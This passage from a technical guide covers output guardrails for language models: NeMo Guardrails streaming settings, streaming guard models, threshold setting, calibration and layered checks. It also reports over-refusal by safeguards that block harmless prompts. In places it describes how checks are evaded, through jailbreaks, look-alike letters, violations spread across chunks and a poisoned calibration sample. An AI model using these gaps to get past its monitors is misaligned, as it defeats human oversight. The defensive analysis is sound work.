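An output rail can call one of NVIDIA's guard models, an open model such as Llama Guard, or a paid outside service. It can also run a self-check, which asks a general language model about the answer. The 2023 version asked "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" and requested a yes or no. Its code blocked the answer if the reply contained the letters "no" and allowed it otherwise, even if the reply was evasive. A self-check therefore needs a rule for replies that are neither yes nor no.

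NeMo Guardrails uses the generator for the self-check unless the developer assigns another model, as NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails* shows. This avoids setting up a second model, but a generator that wrote a harmful answer may also approve it.

In their 2023 moderation test of gpt-3.5-turbo, Rebedea and colleagues used self-checks for both rails. They had only 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, so the improvement from adding the rails was about six prompts. They also tested text-davinci-003, which refused far less often than gpt-3.5-turbo when neither model had rails.

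| Setup | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 with both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both rails | close to 99% | 2% |

With text-davinci-003, 13 harmful prompts got past the input rail and the model's own refusals. Adding the output rail stopped ten of those but also blocked two additional helpful prompts. Both generators are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but they suggest that rails add much more to a generator that rarely refuses than to one that already refuses most harmful requests.

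### Two output rails in parallel

One of NVIDIA's sample configurations runs a guard model and a self-check side by side. This is a shortened version with added comments:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main                # the generator
    engine: nim
    model: meta/llama-3.1-70b-instruct
  - type: content_safety      # the guard model
    engine: nim
    model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety
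rails:
  output:
    parallel: True            # run both checks at once
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
      - self check output     # put a question to a general model
    streaming:
      enabled: True
      stream_first: True      # send text before checking it
      chunk_size: 200
      context_size: 50
```

The first part of the file lists a generator with 70 billion parameters and a guard model with eight billion. The "flows" lines turn on the two rails. The first rail passes the text to the guard model. The second runs the self-check, which uses the generator here because the file specifies no other model for it.

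Text passes only if both rails allow it. The pair therefore catches everything that either rail would catch, but it also combines their false flags. If each rail wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, the pair wrongly flags between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how often both rails make the same mistake.

Running the rails in parallel saves time: if the guard model takes 0.1 seconds and the self-check takes 0.2, both finish in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.3. NVIDIA recommends parallel mode for independent rails that spend their time waiting for an outside model or service, but advises against it for rails that do heavy computation themselves, which may not get any faster. It also warns that input rails that edit the text can give wrong results in parallel. For example, a rail that masks names may finish before or after another rail has read the message.

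In version 0.21.0 of the toolkit, when rails run in parallel on a streaming answer, some failures in running them are only logged as errors, and the text goes through unchecked. The stream does stop if an individual rail reports an internal error. A team can test its own setup by switching off the guard model and seeing whether answers still arrive.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Without streaming, the toolkit waits for the whole answer, checks it and then sends it. A generator that writes 60 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 600-token answer, while the user looks at an empty screen. Streaming removes most of that wait, but the check then runs on an unfinished answer. An answer that begins "To get past the lock, first" might go on to explain lock picking or suggest calling the landlord. Waiting for more text makes the judgment easier, but the system must either hold that text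 back or let the user read it unchecked.

Streaming also increases the number of checks, and each one can raise a false flag. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable fragments. An acceptable answer that goes through 16 checks would have about a 15% chance of being flagged if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99^16). The real figure is probably lower, though still above 1%, because a guard that accepts one part of an answer will tend to accept the next.

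### The toolkit's streaming settings

NeMo Guardrails handles streaming by cutting the answer into chunks and checking each one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the settings and their defaults:

- "enabled" is off by default, and a developer who asks for a stream with output rails gets an error until it is on.
- "chunk_size" is the number of new tokens per check, 200 by default.
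- "context_size" is the number of tokens the toolkit carries over from the previous chunk, 50 by default.
- "stream_first" is on by default, and makes the toolkit send each chunk to the user before checking it.

With these values, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second 151 to 400 and the third 351 to 600. The checks overlap so that a rail can check a sentence that crosses a boundary. When the answer ends, the toolkit also checks any remaining tokens, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* describes.

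When a rail blocks a chunk, the toolkit sends an error message naming the rail and ends the stream. It does not remove text already on the user's screen; NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves that to the application.

According to the configuration guide and the source code, the toolkit waits for a full chunk before showing any text, whether "stream_first" is on or off. Leaving it on, which is the default, therefore saves the user only the time the check takes. *Stream Smarter and Safer* instead describes text as appearing as soon as the generator writes it, which is also the natural reading of the name.

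### A worked example

Suppose the generator writes 600 tokens at 60 tokens a second, each check takes 0.2 seconds, and a violation starts at token 250. Suppose also that the check flags the violation as soon as it reads the chunk that contains it.

| Time | Default setting | Checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 s | User receives tokens 1–200, first check starts | First check starts |
| 3.5 s | First chunk passes | First chunk passes, user receives tokens 1–200 |
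| 6.7 s | User receives tokens 201–400, second check starts | Second check starts |
| 6.9 s | Second chunk fails, stream stops | Second chunk fails, stream stops |
| Text the user has | Tokens 1–400 | Tokens 1–200 |

By default, the user has already received 400 tokens when the stream stops, including 151 tokens of the violation. If the check runs first, the user receives only 200 tokens, all harmless, and waits about 3.5 seconds for them instead of 3.3.

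The default looks like a poor choice here, though not quite as poor as you might think from the token count, because the second chunk arrives all at once and nobody reads 200 tokens in 0.2 seconds. An application that deletes the text when the error arrives could remove most of it before the user reads it. Deletion doesn't help if the stream feeds another program, and a user can still recover the text from the network traffic.

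If nothing had been wrong with the answer, checking first would have delivered the last token after 10.2 seconds instead of 10.0, because generation continues while the checks run and the delays don't accumulate. If each check took three seconds, the user would wait more than six seconds for the first chunk with checking first, and the default would leave unsafe text on the screen for three seconds.

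The chunk size matters more for the waiting time. The next table shows the same example with two other configurations that NVIDIA suggests, one for speed and one for safety. With 50-token chunks, token 250 is the last in its chunk, so the table assumes that the check flags the next chunk.

| Chunk and overlap | Checks per answer | First text, checking first | User has, default | User has, checking first |
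|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 12 | 1.0 s | 300 tokens | 250 tokens |
| 200 and 50 | 3 | 3.5 s | 400 tokens | 200 tokens |
| 300 and 75 | 2 | 5.2 s | 300 tokens | 0 tokens |

Checking each 50-token chunk before showing it would let the first text appear after one second and keep nearly all of the violation from the user. However, it would require 12 checks instead of three, each based on less text. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for rails that need context, such as those that detect invented facts. It warns that checking 128-token chunks is faster but can miss violations that span several chunks.

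### What the overlap leaves out

For each chunk, the toolkit gives a rail the latest user message and the chunk with its overlap, plus any context the developer supplies separately. The rail doesn't receive the rest of the answer or the earlier turns of the conversation.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a smelly drain. The answer names two cleaning products at token 20, and at token 300 it recommends pouring both in together. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, which include the instruction but not the product names, so the rail can't detect whether mixing the two would give off a toxic gas.

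Missing context can also cause false flags. At token 30, an answer about fraud might introduce a typical scam email that it quotes as a warning. A check that reads only the email may well flag it as a real attempt at fraud. Short user messages are another problem, because if the user replies "yes, please" to the assistant's offer to explain something, that latest message doesn't show what the answer is about.

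A longer overlap helps, but no fixed length is enough for every rule. Frost (discussed below) points out that a forbidden pattern can begin in one chunk, continue for longer than the overlap and end in a later chunk. One remedy is to check the complete answer again after the stream ends, and the toolkit has a separate function for this. This check comes too late to stop the user from reading the answer, but the application can still withdraw it or send it for review.

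### Judging every token

Research models for streaming avoid the gap by taking the whole answer so far into account. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, adds a small classification layer to a language model to label each new token safe, controversial or unsafe, given everything before it. Its training data marks where each unsafe answer becomes unsafe, so the model learns to find that point. Qwen lists support for 119 languages.

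Judging an answer before it is complete reduces accuracy somewhat. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on six sets of responses. With eight billion parameters, the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers has an average F1 of 83.6%, and the streaming version has 80.4%. Both figures are for the strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. A larger model doesn't seem to help, since the streaming version with four billion parameters scored slightly higher, at 81.0%.

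Speed is less of a problem. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming guards. At 60 tokens a second, the generator takes about 17 milliseconds per token, so even the slowest of these guards would keep up. It would fall behind a generator that wrote more than about 105 tokens a second. (Probes, which read the generator's internal activations, can be cheaper still but require access to the generator.)

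A token-level guard can also react to an alarming word before the sentence makes its meaning clear. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a guard that blocks an answer about preventing an overdose when it reaches the word "overdose". They tested guards on four sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the answers. With the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, 28.4% of these prompts ended in a wrongful refusal, compared with 11.4% for the largest. The rates should be much lower in ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer such prompts.

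FreoStream adds a second check to the smallest model. When the guard flags a token, the same model, with a small add-on trained for reasoning, predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The rate of wrongful refusals was 7.2% with the second check and 28.7% without it, so the check accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But the answer keeps streaming during the reasoning, which can run to 1,024 tokens, so the user may read more of a harmful answer than with a guard that stops at the first flag.

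Wang and colleagues also disguised harmful requests with four known attack methods. On average, 17.2% of the attacks succeeded against the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and 24.0% against the largest, which had refused fewer harmless prompts. Against FreoStream, 12.5% succeeded, but its developers had trained it on harmful prompts that they rewrote with jailbreak attacks.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

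Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a model that estimates how harmful an answer is likely to become. After the words "To build a bomb, first you must", a guard that tries to detect the point where an answer turns harmful may still label the text "safe", because nothing dangerous has appeared yet. StreamGuard should already give it a high score, because most continuations would be harmful.

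To produce training targets, the team took the beginning of an answer and had other models complete it. It used four models and drew four continuations from each. A judge, in this case the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard, scored every completed answer between 0 and 1. The target is the average:

target = (1 / M) × Σ judge(prompt, beginning + continuation m)

Here M is the number of continuations, 16 in the main setup. If the judge scores 12 of them as 1 and the other 4 as 0, the target is 12/16, or 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer turned harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. The sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and outputs one score per token.

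On the six response sets, the eight-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. It leads the best streaming Qwen3Guard, a smaller model that scores 81.0%, by less than a point. Both score lower than the full-answer model, which reaches 83.6%.

Kavumba and colleagues also tested how early each guard flags an unsafe answer, using 813 such answers in which people had marked the sentence where the violation starts. A flag counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence.

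| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Never flagged | False positive rate on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The false positive rates come from a separate set of harmless answers whose wording resembles that of unsafe ones. These rates matter because a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on the timing test, where every answer is unsafe. In 91% of the timing examples, the violation is in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence of how well a guard handles an answer that goes wrong at token 250. A flag can also count as on time when it comes at the last word of the offending sentence, by which point the user may already have read the rest of it.

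How the team combines the judge's scores determines how readily the guard flags an answer. When the training target was the worst score among the 16 continuations, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but the false positive rate rose to 6.8% and the average F1 fell to 79.0%. Any forecast can block an answer that would have turned out fine. The forecasts also depend on the models that wrote the continuations, and a product's own generator may be more or less likely than those models to turn a risky opening into harmful advice. StreamGuard also learns the judge's mistakes, since the judge supplies its training scores.

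### Holding back a sentence at a time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks text before the user receives it, but in much smaller chunks than NeMo Guardrails. It collects tokens until a sentence is complete, then judges the whole answer so far. Meanwhile, the generator writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The user receives each sentence only after it has passed.

Holding each piece of an answer in a buffer while the guard checks it adds little delay, because the generator keeps writing in the meantime. Yu and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the generator for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the answer finished only 36 milliseconds later than it would have unscreened, at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens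 a second, the generator finished each piece before the guard had checked the previous one, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. The simulations leave out the waiting that occurs when many users share one guard.

At 60 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes about 0.17 seconds to write, so SentGuard would show the first text after roughly 0.2 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for NeMo Guardrails when it uses its default chunk size and checks text before showing it. But SentGuard rereads the answer so far at each check. For a 600-token answer in ten-token sentences, it makes 60 checks and reads 18,300 tokens in total, compared with 700 for three overlapping chunks. A server can reuse much of the work on earlier sentences, but the guard still has to run 60 times.

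Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. One of the five sets comes from SentGuard's developers, and the next table shows their results averaged over the other four.

| Guard | Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.7% | 8.1% |
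| WildGuard | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-answer version | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.0% | 7.7% |

SentGuard detects unsafe answers sooner than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with nearly the same rate of false flags. WildGuard and the full-answer Qwen3Guard find unsafe answers fairly early but interrupt many more safe ones. They do much worse on the developers' own set, which includes the generator's reasoning as well as its answers. Both wrongly flagged about 45% of the safe items, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. NeMo Guardrails makes it easy to send fragments to a guard model trained on complete answers, but a developer who does this should first measure false flags on fragments.

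SentGuard seems to catch unsafe answers early because it was trained on unfinished answers. When Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences on WildGuard's test set. Adding unfinished answers to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

Even so, a false flag rate of 7% or 8% would be hard to accept in most products, since the guard would cut off about one in thirteen harmless answers. The test sets contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects, so ordinary users would probably see fewer interruptions. SentGuard also can't take back sentences it has already approved, so if a harmful plan unfolds through innocent-looking steps, users will see part of it before the guard reacts.

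*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) takes a similar approach with ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter guard that also accepts images. It outputs a single probability without writing any reasoning, so it needs little enough compute to run again at every sentence boundary. In its developers' experiments, reasoning helped with judging prompts, where the user's intent can be hard to read, but not with judging responses. They suggest that a harmful response usually states the harm openly.

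### Exact matching for declared rules

All of these guards make statistical judgments and will sometimes be wrong, but a system can do better for a few narrow rules. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a method for rules that an answer breaks once two text patterns have both appeared anywhere in it. A company could use such a rule to stop any answer that contains both a secret project's code name and the words "launch date".

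The method tracks partial matches as the text arrives, so it doesn't need to overlap chunks or rescan the whole answer. It checks each chunk before release and withholds the one that would complete a violation. This is difficult because a match can disappear when more text arrives. Suppose a rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same answer, and the first chunk is "color". This looks like a match until the next chunk begins with "s" and turns the word into "colors". The method has to drop that match but keep a later one if "color" is followed by a space. If "shape" then arrives, the method withholds that chunk immediately, even though the next letter might have made the word "shapes".

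Frost proves that for rules in this format, the method makes the same decision at every step as a program that rescans all the text so far, however the text is split into chunks. The two never disagreed in tests on 101,653 cases with a company's private rules and 100,345 cases with a public substitute. With 64-character chunks, the method processed 16,384 characters in 30 milliseconds, while rescanning took 97. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, taking 12 milliseconds while the method took 29. Frost founded the company that uses the method, and nobody outside it had repeated the tests.

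The guarantee covers only the rules as written. An answer that calls the secret project "the thing we discussed" passes, and so does one that spells the code name with look-alike letters from another alphabet. Frost doesn't measure how much harmful content the company's rules catch. It presents the method as a backstop to use alongside a learned guard.

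## Setting thresholds and counting errors at real traffic rates

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either missed violations or wrongly blocked answers at the expense of more of the other, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling violations from acceptable answers. The right threshold depends partly on how rare violations are in real traffic. Scores on public tests are a poor guide to choosing it because violations make up about half the items in many of those tests.

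### Why rare violations lower precision

Suppose a product sends a million answers and 1,000 of them violate the policy, a base rate of 0.1%. A check with 90% recall flags 900 of the violations. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable answers. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision is 8.3%.

On a balanced test with 1,000 answers of each kind, the same check would flag 900 violations and 10 acceptable answers, for a precision of about 99%. The general formula, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, is:

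precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When violations are rare, about half of a check's flags are correct only if its false positive rate is roughly as low as the base rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows how the base rate affects a phishing filter. The filter's precision was 99.2% on a test set where about half the emails were phishing or spam, and fell to 70.7% when that share dropped to 2%.

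The next table shows how an invented check might perform on the million answers at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations flagged | Acceptable answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 0.05% | 600 | about 500 | 55% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 removes 95% of the false flags but lets through 300 more violations. A better classifier might keep 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.05%, which would give a precision of about 64%. At one minute per flag, human review would take about 180 hours for the classifier with a 1% false positive rate and 23 hours for the better one.

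Base rates also differ between categories. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates users' exposure to harmful content by combining models' refusal rates with the share of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Models refused sexual content about as often as violent or extremist content, but estimated exposure to it was about ten times as high because users asked for it much more often. A threshold that works well for a common category may produce almost nothing but false flags in a rare one.

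### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

A practical way to set a threshold is to start with the false positive rate that the product can tolerate. If reviewers can handle 500 false flags per million answers, the limit is 0.05%. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Collect a large sample of ordinary answers that the classifier did not train on, and remove any violations.
2. Score the sample and set the threshold so that only the tolerable share scores above it.
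3. Measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of known violations.
4. Run the check in shadow mode, on live traffic but without blocking anyone, and read what it flags.

The first step matters because violations tend to get the highest scores. In raw traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, they could fill the whole 0.05% allowance and push the threshold above the scores of most violations. If recall is too low in the third step, the developer needs a better classifier or a milder response to a flag, such as a warning, that makes more false positives tolerable.

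Anthropic used a similar procedure for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which paired an input check with an output check to block help with weapons. An early version, tuned mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, the team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold of a later classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and tested their final system on production traffic in shadow mode.

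Low limits require large samples. With 2,000 acceptable answers, a limit of 0.05% allows just one flag, so chance has a big influence on where the threshold ends up. Bista and colleagues use a method called conformal calibration that allows for this. It compares each new item with n items known to be acceptable:

p = (1 + number of acceptable items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags an email if p is at or below the target rate. With 2,000 acceptable emails and a target of 1%, it flags a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. This keeps the expected false positive rate within the target if future acceptable emails resemble the sample, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

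Conformal calibration also can't make up for coarse scores. Bista and colleagues asked two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used only 11 values and GPT-4o only 10, so many emails tied and the threshold could move only in large jumps. For Claude, an ordinary threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate on validation data gave 4.0% on the test emails. Conformal calibration lowered this to 0.8% but also reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, it reduced recall to 56.4%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with some randomness in its answers, produced finer scores and raised recall to 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

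Shadow mode can reveal false flags that a test set doesn't contain. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check that looked for repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated text. On its first production run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources repeated. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before it could affect anyone, and the check then ran for 26 days without a flag. But that period without flags provides little evidence about recall. In the million-answer example, the check misses 100 violations among 989,110 unflagged answers, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would expect to find about one. The third step therefore needs a set of known violations.

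A threshold can also stop working when the generator changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which read the generator's internal activations. They set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and compared 18 cases before and after a model update. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe in that case still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so a developer who looked only at a ranking score would have missed the problem.

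Setting the threshold again on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase. But when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The stored sample therefore needs protection from tampering. A guard model that reads only text doesn't depend on the generator's activations, but a new generator may write differently, so the procedure is worth repeating for guard models too.

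### Combining two checks

If either of two checks can block an answer, a violation gets through only when both miss it. Suppose one misses 10% of violations and the other misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Their false positive rates nearly add together, so if those rates are 1% and 2%, the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%, of acceptable answers.

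The 2% miss rate is optimistic, because two models with similar training data may have trouble with the same slang or the same disguised requests. If the second check misses everything that the first one misses, the combined miss rate stays at 10% and the second check contributes only false flags. For cases in between, with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

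Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, and the formula simplifies to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of language models on true-or-false judgments. At that value, the pair would miss 5% of violations, half as many as the better check alone but well above the 2% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. Policy checks may have a different correlation, so a developer should run both on the same known violations and count the ones that both miss. Choosing models from different families may not help much, since it barely reduced shared errors in that study.

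When defenses wrongly refuse the same prompts, the combined false positive rate is lower than it would be if their errors were independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines seven defenses against jailbreaks, the strictest of which refused 39% of harmless prompts by itself. If the seven had made independent errors, at least one of them would have refused 81% of the prompts, but because their refusals overlapped, the figure was 60%. Yet when all seven ran together as one system, it refused 83%, because the defenses affected one another. Developers therefore need to measure the assembled system as well as its parts.

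A system could instead block only when both checks flag an answer. If each check's error rates stayed the same and their errors were still independent, the combined false positive rate would fall to 0.02%, but the combined miss rate would rise to 28%.

### Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance

A guard model is calibrated if its scores match the actual rate of violations, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are violations. The threshold procedure above doesn't require calibration, since it uses only the order of the scores. Calibration matters when someone reads a score as a probability, for example to decide which answers are uncertain enough for human review.

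The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts verdicts into groups by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 200 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0, or 12%.

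*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. Llama Guard 3 had errors of 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. An accurate guard could still be badly calibrated. On prompts disguised with jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

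They also gave Llama Guard 3 a blank response to judge. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the user's prompt was harmless and 16.4% when it was harmful, so the score for a response partly depended on the prompt. This could cause false flags on responses that handle a harmful prompt well.

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. It converts a score s to log-odds, divides by a number T fitted on labeled examples, and converts back:

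z = ln(s / (1 − s)), new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 3, temperature scaling changes a score of 0.95 to 0.73 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. It keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help a guard that scores an acceptable answer above a violation. A threshold of 0.95 on the old scores flags exactly the same answers as 0.73 on the new ones. But a developer who rescales the scores and leaves the threshold at 0.95 will flag far fewer answers, because an answer now needs an original score above 0.9998 to be flagged.

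The fitted value of T may not suit other data. When Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small test set and applied it elsewhere, Llama Guard 3's average error on responses fell only from 24.0% to 22.0%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

A perfectly calibrated score can become inaccurate when the base rate changes. On a test where half the answers are violations, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that an answer is a violation. If the base rate is 0.1%, and violations and acceptable answers each score as they did in the test, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a 0.4% chance. To get accurate probabilities, a team has to calibrate on traffic with a realistic share of violations.

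### Models that flag too much or too little

Models also differ in which error they tend to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, combined seven public test sets into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. It tested whether six general-purpose models and four guard models flagged each item. The table shows results for the four guard models and three of the general-purpose models.

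| Model | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B (general) | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B (general) | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The general models wrongly flagged 32.9% of acceptable items on average, more than any guard. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many harmful items, partly because some fell outside their policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because the training data for each overlapped with one test set. The guards' figures also leave out a set of moral judgments that content policies don't cover.

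These are the models' default verdicts, and a different threshold would change both columns. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the threshold. Each general model answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, the share of acceptable items that OLMo flagged on the moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of harmful items it missed fell from 80% to 2%. A team that uses a general model as a check should settle the prompt before setting the threshold.

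All six general models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Fitting a temperature for each model reduced its calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of the original, without changing any verdict. Sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers would have lowered the average error rate from 26% on all items to 15% on the rest. For OLMo, the rate would have fallen only from 32% to 25%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

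The items are in English. Only one of the seven sets consists of prompt-response pairs, so the study is weaker evidence about output checks than about moderation in general.

### What each error costs

Hu compares models with a simple cost formula, where b is the base rate, f the false positive rate, m the miss rate, and λ the number of false flags that would be as costly as one miss:

cost = (1 − b) × f + b × λ × m

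With 1% harmful content and λ = 1, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the general models, at about 0.10. But the comparison leaves out having no check, which would miss everything and flag nothing, for a weighted error of only 0.01. Using OLMo would therefore be worse than using no check. A check is worth running only if a miss is worse than the false flags made for each violation caught. In the million-answer example, the check with the 1% false positive rate makes about 11 false flags per catch, so a miss must be at least 11 times as bad as a false flag. With a 0.05% false positive rate, the check makes about one false flag for every two catches.

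For self-harm instructions, a miss could lead to a death, so a low threshold makes sense even if most flags are wrong. The system can also reduce the harm from false flags by adding a helpline number instead of blocking the answer, though it should still withhold actual instructions.

Thresholds are harder to set for medical answers because blocking an answer can also cause injury. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler needs a quick answer, and a classifier may mistake the question for a request for a lethal dose. Several thresholds can work better than one. Bista and colleagues divide emails into four tiers by p-value. Their system clears emails above 0.10, sends those above 0.01 and up to 0.10 to an analyst, sends those at or below 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks only those at or below 0.005. A live chat leaves no time for an analyst's review, but the middle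 tiers could trigger a warning or a switch to a more careful model.

False flags can also fall mostly on one group of users. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) chose thresholds for a classifier of cyberattack requests by weighting each error rate: 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging harmless security questions. Flagging ordinary traffic has the highest weight because attacks are rare. The team accepted occasional flags on security questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless short security prompts.

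At that rate, a security researcher who asks ten such questions a day has about a 50% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. During an attack, a block could take up time the defenders don't have. Bianco (2026), writing for the security group Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models are already hampering incident response. These errors barely change the average false positive rate, because few users are security professionals. A developer who expects such users should measure the false positive rate for them separately, and could set a higher threshold for those whose work the developer can verify.

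## Cutting the cost with cascades and probes

Checking every answer takes extra computation, even for the great majority that break no rules. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it reduced this computation for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added almost a quarter to the computation needed to run the generator. The January 2026 version needs about a thirtieth of that added computation.

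### From a list of rules to training data

The "constitution" is a plain-language policy that lists what to block and what to allow. In an example about chemical weapons from *Constitutional Classifiers*, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic found the allowed list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. It used the list to generate harmless training examples close to the forbidden subject, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag all chemistry.

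Language models turn the list into training data in four steps:

1. A model without any training to refuse writes questions that cover the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question.
3. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
4. The developers produce further versions of each example, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it, and keep the original label.

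They also add attacks written by a language model and a pool of harmless text from contractors. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifier. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these classifiers learn their policy in training, so a new rule requires retraining. Their training data also includes a language model's simulations of what people ask, and Anthropic suggests that data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

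The 2025 system trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the stream stops. In training, the developers combined two versions of the estimate:

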